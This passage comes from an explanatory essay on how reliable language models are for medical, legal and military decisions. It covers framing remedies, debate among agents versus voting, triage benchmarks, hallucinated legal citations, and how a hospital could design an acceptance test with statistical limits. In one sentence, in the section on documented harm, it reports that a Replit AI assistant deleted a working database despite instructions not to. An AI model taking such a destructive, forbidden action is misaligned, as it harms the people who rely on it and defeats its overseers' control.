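For gain-loss framing, the simplest remedy is to rewrite the question. If a patient types that 90 of 100 operations succeed, a program can add "10 of 100 fail" to the prompt before the model receives it. Zhang and colleagues call this probability canonicalization. They tested it on 32 scenarios with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared it with a "frame-robust" prompt that told the model to work out both probabilities itself and base its advice on them.

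| Prompt | Recommendation changed | Changed between yes and no | Extra risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational, no remedy | 34.2% | 0.5% | 0.36 |
| Frame-robust instruction | 22.8% | 1.6% | 0.15 |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% | 0.3% | −0.01 |

The 6.7% is about what chance alone would produce, since repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time. The instruction removed only about a third of the changes. It leaves the one-sided wording in the prompt, whereas stating both probabilities makes the two versions nearly the same. The result therefore shows that a developer can remove the frame by adding a sentence or two, not that the models became less sensitive to framing.

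The rewriting program has to find the probability and identify its complement, which is easy for success and failure but not for every risk. If a leaflet gives a 90% chance of pain relief and a 4% chance of infection, the two figures aren't complements because they describe different outcomes. The method also doesn't help with prompts whose slant comes from the story rather than a number.

### Steering a model's internal state

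*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model's choice between two options changes when a dilemma is slanted. Its benchmark rewrites dilemmas about law, medical triage, morals and personal obligations in three ways: telling the story in terms that favour one set of values, describing an option's consequences as immediate or distant, or making an option more vivid.

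Their remedy, VALIGN, acts on the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the prompt partway through the network. It has three parts:

1. A standing instruction tells the model to step back from the presentation and let its core values guide it.
2. The program asks the model which values it uses to make decisions, and extracts from its hidden state a direction w that represents the answer. When a dilemma arrives, the program adds a multiple of w to the hidden state.
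3. The program compares hidden states for plain and reworded versions of many dilemmas, finds the four directions v₁ to v₄ along which they differ most, and removes them.

If h is the original hidden state and α sets the strength of the push, the new state h′ is

h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − Σ (h* · vᵢ)vᵢ

| Model | Choice changed, no remedy | With an instruction to be objective | With VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
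| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

VALIGN helped all three models, though it helped Mistral only a little. Unlike the frame-robust prompt, the instruction to be objective greatly increased how often the models' choices differed between framings, to 50 to 53%. Two independent coin tosses differ half of the time, so this rate suggests that the instruction disrupted the models' choices in general rather than making them more sensitive to slanted wording.

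The benchmark is a less clean test of consistency than a pair of complementary probabilities. One of its examples turns "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a careful reader could judge the two differently. Hwang and colleagues also slanted each dilemma against the model's original choice, so the rates show how often models change their choice when deliberately pushed, not in ordinary use. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement either, because a model that always picked option A would never change its choice. VALIGN also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a hospital running an open model could use it, but a patient can't apply it to a commercial chatbot.

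### Tools, and agents that debate

Jiang and colleagues proposed a broader change, from single models to systems that combine models with tools and with one another. The argument for tools is strong where a task has an exact procedure. A calculator returns the same result for the same numbers however the problem is worded, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to hard probability problems became nearly right once it could run code. But the model must first turn the question into a calculation, and if the wording leads it to enter the wrong number, the tool will calculate with that number. Jiang and colleagues concede that most such methods rely on outside help and do not make the model itself more rational.

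Their case for combining models relied largely on debate, in which several copies of a model first answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and may revise its own, and after a few rounds a vote decides the final answer. The survey reports gains from three 2023 studies: up to 4.9% in one, 7.2 to 15.9% in factual accuracy in another, and 16.0% on reasoning tasks in the third.

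Most studies of that period compared a debate with one answer from one model, which is far cheaper. With K agents, T rounds and r as the share of a call's tokens that the model writes itself, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives the number of single answers that would use as many tokens as the debate:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Suppose three agents debate for three rounds, and reading an answer takes half as much compute as writing one. The agents write 9 answers. In the second and third rounds, each agent also reads the other two agents' latest answers, which adds 12 readings, equivalent to writing 6 more answers. The debate therefore uses as much compute as writing 15 answers, or 22.5 if each agent rereads the whole discussion, including its own answers, each round. A fair test compares the debate with a vote over about that many sampled answers.

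Debate between agents has mostly done worse than a vote over several answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed 2025 results by Choi and colleagues, in which a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote over five answers 74.7%. The five votes were the debaters' own opening answers, so the discussion lowered accuracy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single greedy answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the system was compared with a vote or another sampled baseline.

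Ferreira and colleagues compared a debate among three agents over three rounds with a vote over nine answers. Debate scored about the same as voting on mathematics and general knowledge and 2.3 points lower on common sense, while using 3.4 times as many tokens and taking 1.6 times as long. Debates between different models also scored about one point lower than votes among those same models. Giving the agents contrasting personalities lowered accuracy. Long debates could also exceed the amount of text a model can take in, with no error message. Correcting this brought debate from 1.8 points behind voting to a tie, so some earlier studies may have underrated debate.

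Agents that debate correct some of each other's errors, mostly in the first exchange, but they also persuade each other to abandon right answers. Suppose each round corrects 30% of the agents who are wrong and misleads 10% of those who are right. A group that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 66% after one round, while one that starts at 85% falls to 81%. With more rounds, both approach 75%, where the two effects cancel, so under these assumptions debate helps weaker models that start below that level and harms stronger ones that start above it.

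The number of tokens a system may use for reasoning also matters. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that require several facts, running it either as a single model or as a sequence of agents with the same total allowance. With 100 tokens, the agents scored 46.2% and the single model 33.3%, but the agents also wrote almost four times as many visible words, which the allowance did not count. With 1,000 tokens, the single model scored 55.1% and the agents 50.7%. With 10,000, the single model still led by about three points.

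Discussion could add something that voting can't if each agent had different evidence. For example, one might read a patient's scans while another read her hospital's report. Agents given the same prompt have no new facts to exchange. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested divided evidence with one open model. The debate beat a vote that used less computing, but it scored below chance on four-option questions and below a control debate with messages unrelated to the question.

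## Deciding whether a model is reliable enough for high-stakes use

None of these remedies removes the failures completely, so anyone who uses a model for high-stakes work has to decide how many errors to accept. The patient decides for herself, but her hospital would decide for thousands of people if it let a model answer their messages. Researchers have tested models on medical, legal and military questions, mostly using written cases with nobody at risk. There is much less evidence of what goes wrong in actual use, and it comes from court records, audits and incident reports.

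### Simulated patients

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a patient's way of writing changes a model's advice. The researchers took health questions from Reddit and summaries of cancer patients, and changed them in nine ways that should not affect treatment. For example, they swapped or removed the patient's gender, added typing errors or extra spaces, or made the tone more dramatic. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each version three times. The researchers then compared the advice with that given for the original message, and subtracted the changes that occurred when they sent the original again.

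Models changed their advice on whether to manage a medical problem at home about 7 percentage points more often when the prompt was altered than when the same prompt was repeated. The increase was 13 points for a dramatic tone and 6 points for extra spaces. Models also wrongly switched to recommending home care about 4 points more often. A language model wrote the dramatic versions and may have accidentally changed some medical facts. A simple program added the spaces, so changed facts can't explain the effect of the spaces.

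*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five newer models, from 2024 and 2025, with ten physicians. It treated the majority opinion of three physicians on the original message as the right answer. GPT-4o matched that answer 91.7% of the time, and the ten physicians matched it 90.5% of the time. When the tone of the message became more dramatic, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. MedGemma-27B had the lowest accuracy on the original messages but never lost more than 4 points.

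The rewriting could have changed the medical facts here too, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority opinion stayed the same. GPT-4o then lost 3.6 points on average across all kinds of change, and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. The physicians' results barely changed, but that means little because the researchers had selected the cases for that stability.

The two studies found errors in opposite directions. In the first, the changes led models to recommend less care. In the second, most models recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, and often recommended even more after a change. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will err on the side of caution.

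Results from tests of newer products can depend heavily on a few cases. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health chatbot on triage, the task of deciding how urgently someone needs care. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). All 64 responses were to versions of just four descriptions, which covered an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes and varied details such as race and sex. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot made no such errors in another 128 responses about strokes and three other classic emergencies. The 52% is therefore not an estimate of the share of real emergencies it would miss.

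The required answer format also matters. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used their own asthma case to test models. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care in 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter from A to D, but always did when it could answer freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. On the four emergency descriptions from the earlier study, however, six models understated the urgency more often in free text (50% of responses) than in the original format (17%). All of those free-text errors were advice to be seen the same day, which the graders placed one level below an emergency.

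*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers newer models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 8% of its high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%, with 50 such responses per model. Even if the 50 responses were independent, ChatGPT-5.5's four errors would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%.

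### Simulated disputes and nuclear crises

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 questions from US appeal cases in which the judges split two to one. They changed the names, summarised the facts and both sides' arguments, and asked which party should win. Each model answered every question 20 times at a temperature of zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not name the same winner every time on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The reasoning model o1 was inconsistent on 14 of 50 questions, though at a temperature of 1.

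A model's answers to a question counted as unstable if even one of the 20 differed from the rest. A model that favoured one party 95% of the time would therefore count as unstable on 64% of questions, so the figures make the models look more evenly divided than they were. The stable answers were not much use either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreed with the court only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

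A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. A lawyer who asked the question only once would see a competent argument and have no sign that the next run might support the other side.

The most extensive military test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026). International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, which became 9,514 prompts with different countries and added sentences. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each prompt five times. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed on only 43% of prompts. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for Zhipu's GLM-4.7.

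A model that picked its favourite option 84.5% of the time would also give five matching answers about 43% of the time, so the models may often have had a clear favourite. Some of the disagreement may come from position bias, since the options appeared in a new order on every run. Three models made nuclear choices more often after the researchers added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. I wouldn't call this a framing effect, because a threat to survival is a new fact. Similarly, in the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline, but a deadline can be a good reason to act differently.

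These tests have no right answers. They can show that an adviser's recommendation depends on chance, but not which recommendation was better.

### Documented errors and harm

Invented legal citations are the best-documented errors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such decisions. It held 2,334 in late November 2026, a total he doesn't consider large (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of that year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools. Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

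Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly lists cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so its total is a minimum that leaves out errors nobody noticed. The total can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. For legal research tools with retrieval, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%.

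Documented harm to patients is harder to find. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* covers studies in which tools understated urgency in 2% to 17% of assessments. None of these studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the tool. That is somewhat reassuring, but one of the studies covered only 126 assessments, too few to rule out rare harm.

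Models that act on their own can do damage directly, not only through the advice they give. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several incidents, including one in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a working database despite instructions not to.

### Reliability and accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an average success rate hides what matters most in such incidents. They tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web searches and work with files. From the other, τ-bench, they used 26 simulated customer-service requests. Their twelve metrics cover four properties:

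- consistency, or whether repeated runs have the same result, follow the same steps and use similar resources
- robustness to reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does

Outcome consistency is the simplest of the twelve. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its score on that task is

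outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The score equals one minus twice the chance that two runs give different results. At p = 0.8, two runs differ 32% of the time, so the score is 0.36.

| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency | Chance that five runs all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 0% | 1 | 0% |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. The score also tends to be too high when researchers estimate the success rate p from a few runs. With five runs per task, as in this study, an agent with a true success rate of 80% would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36.

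Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but outcome consistency remained low, and many models were still sensitive to rewording.

Part of the lag comes from how the overall score works. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time falls from 1 to 0 on outcome consistency, which makes up a ninth of the overall score. Two of the three robustness measures make up another two ninths, and most models were already near the maximum on both, so those had little room to rise. The lag is therefore weaker evidence than the low consistency itself. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one set of tools for each.

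### Designing an acceptance test

Other people's benchmark results can help a hospital choose which models to try, but not decide whether to use one. Suppose a hospital wants a model to read messages from people recovering at home after surgery and mark each one "urgent" or "routine". The worst error is to mark a message routine when the writer is bleeding internally, while marking a routine message urgent only wastes a nurse's time. The hospital should count the two kinds of error separately, because a low total could still include several dangerous ones.

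The test should use real patient messages, with names removed and spelling mistakes left in. Clinicians should agree on the right answers before they see the model's. Faulty answers can distort even a published test. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The model should also answer in the form that the hospital will use, since requiring a letter affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers.

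The next step is to set limits before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a hospital that has already paid for the system will be tempted to accept whatever results it gets. The limits below are invented, and a real hospital would base its own on how harmful each error is and how well its nurses perform.

| Test | What the hospital does | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Sends 300 different urgent messages and 300 routine ones, once each | No urgent message marked routine, and at most 60 routine ones marked urgent |
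| Repeats | Sends 100 of the urgent messages five times each, in new chats | No message marked routine in any run |
| Paraphrases | Rewrites those 100 messages in five styles, such as anxious, blunt or badly spelled | At most one message marked routine in any style |
| Frames | Adds a leading question ("This is normal, right?") or gives the same risk as a chance of recovery and as a chance of complications | At most one message whose mark changes with the frame |

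The hospital can't choose how its patients write, so the paraphrase limit works like Reliable@k, which counts a question as correct only if the model gets every wording right. The hospital can base its frames on FramingQA and the advice scenarios by Zhang and colleagues. The model has to meet every limit, because if the hospital averaged the four results, a good score on repeats could make up for a missed haemorrhage. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for the same reason.

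### How many cases are enough

Suppose the model marks all 300 urgent messages correctly. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − f)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.00994

If a model makes no errors on n test cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is approximately 3/n. A perfect result on 300 cases therefore still allows a failure rate of about 1%. For a hospital that receives 5,000 urgent messages a year, that could mean 50 missed emergencies.

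| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 messages raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. The hospital would need to test about 470 messages, with only one failure, to show that the rate is below 1%.

Only urgent messages count towards these numbers, because a routine message can't be a missed emergency. If 2% of all messages are urgent, a random sample of 300 will contain about six. Even if the model gets all six right, its failure rate could still be as high as 39%. The hospital therefore has to search its records for urgent messages instead of testing whatever arrives in a week.

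The hospital also can't reach 300 by sending ten messages 30 times each. All 30 answers to a message share its wording and medical facts, so if the model misunderstands the message once, it will probably do so again. Suppose the model always fails on 5% of urgent messages, perhaps those that describe bleeding in an unusual way, and never on the rest. There is a 60% chance that ten messages would include none of that 5%, in which case the hospital would record 300 successes. With 300 different messages, the chance of including none of them is about one in five million.

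The formula for correlated votes roughly estimates the loss. If repeated answers to one message have a correlation of 0.5, ten messages sent 30 times each are worth about 19 independent trials. Jensen and colleagues dealt with this in their nuclear benchmark by treating the scenario, not the response, as the unit of analysis. Repeats are still useful for measuring run-to-run variation, which can't be measured with one answer to each of 300 messages.

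Testing several versions of the system also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 messages without an error. If the hospital tested ten such versions on separate sets of 300, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass. The hospital should choose a version using one set of messages and run the acceptance test on another.

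### Comparing the model with people

Rejecting a model that fails in 1% of emergencies doesn't bring the failure rate down to zero, because someone else then has to read the messages, and people are inconsistent too. In the disease problem of 1981, physicians showed the same reversal as students. *Sense and Sensitivity* took the majority opinion of three physicians as the right answer, and physicians matched it 90.5% of the time. If that figure comes from the same three opinions, all three agreed on only about 70% of the questions.

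Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, had 36 medical students and four models make similar decisions. The students who read a case were unanimous about 14 percentage points less often than the models were. This comparison favors the models because they almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended a test or referral, and it is easy to agree when giving nearly every patient the same answer.

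The hospital should therefore give its nurses the same messages and grade both sets of answers without telling the graders which came from the model. If the nurses miss 4% of emergencies and the model misses 2%, the model is the better choice on that measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the hospital would need about 1,100 urgent messages each for the nurses and the model, though fewer might be enough if both read the same ones.

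A model and a nurse can have the same error rate but pose different risks. Suppose two nurses each miss 5% of emergencies, independently. A patient with an emergency who consults both has a 0.25% chance that both will miss it. If she instead asks two hospitals that use the same model, also with a 5% miss rate, the chance could be close to 5%, because the second copy may make the same mistake as the first. A fault in a widely used model can affect everyone who describes a symptom in a certain way.

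Switching to another company's model may not help much. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that the three models they tested agreed with one another on 70 to 79% of answers, far more often than they agreed with the court. The summaries may have favoured one side, which would make all three models lean the same way. But a shared error is easier to correct once somebody finds it, because changing one model takes far less time than retraining thousands of nurses.

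### What a human reviewer can miss

Many organisations plan to have a person check the output, which can make an imperfect model acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. How much the checking helps depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors reduces the rate to 1%, while one who catches 30% reduces it only to 3.5%.

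Fluent errors are easy to miss. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented ones. Preprint moderators and journal checks caught only a fraction of these. Reviewers will probably miss errors in reasoning more often, because they are harder to check than references.

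Training users does not guarantee a proper check either. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. When he was told that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place. The court fined him $2,500. The cases were real, so a search for invented citations would have found nothing wrong, and someone had to read the decisions to find the error.

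A model's output can also change the reviewer's judgement. The medical students in *The MedPerturb Dataset* recommended more home care and fewer tests when they read a summary written by GPT-4 instead of the original case. The summaries may have left out important facts, in which case the students responded sensibly to what they read, but a hospital whose nurses would see only the summary would still face the same problem.

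The hospital can measure its reviewers as it measures the model. It can slip known errors into the output during the trial and count how many the nurses catch, with a limit set in advance. Nurses should read the patient's message and decide how urgent it is before they see the model's mark. This uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save, but without it the hospital doesn't know whether the check works.

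### Testing again after a change

A passing result applies only to the system the hospital tested. A new model version, a rewritten instruction or a different set of retrieved documents can introduce new errors, even when the number of right answers also rises, as it did with Claude Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their results for ChatGPT Health describe one point in time.

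The hospital should therefore ask its supplier for a fixed model version and notice of any change, and repeat the whole test before switching. Each test should include some new messages, because staff will have adjusted the instructions to fix failures on the old ones. Between tests, nurses can read a random sample of the messages marked routine and report every missed emergency. The hospital should also decide beforehand how many missed emergencies would lead it to turn the system off, and keep enough nurses to read the messages if it does.
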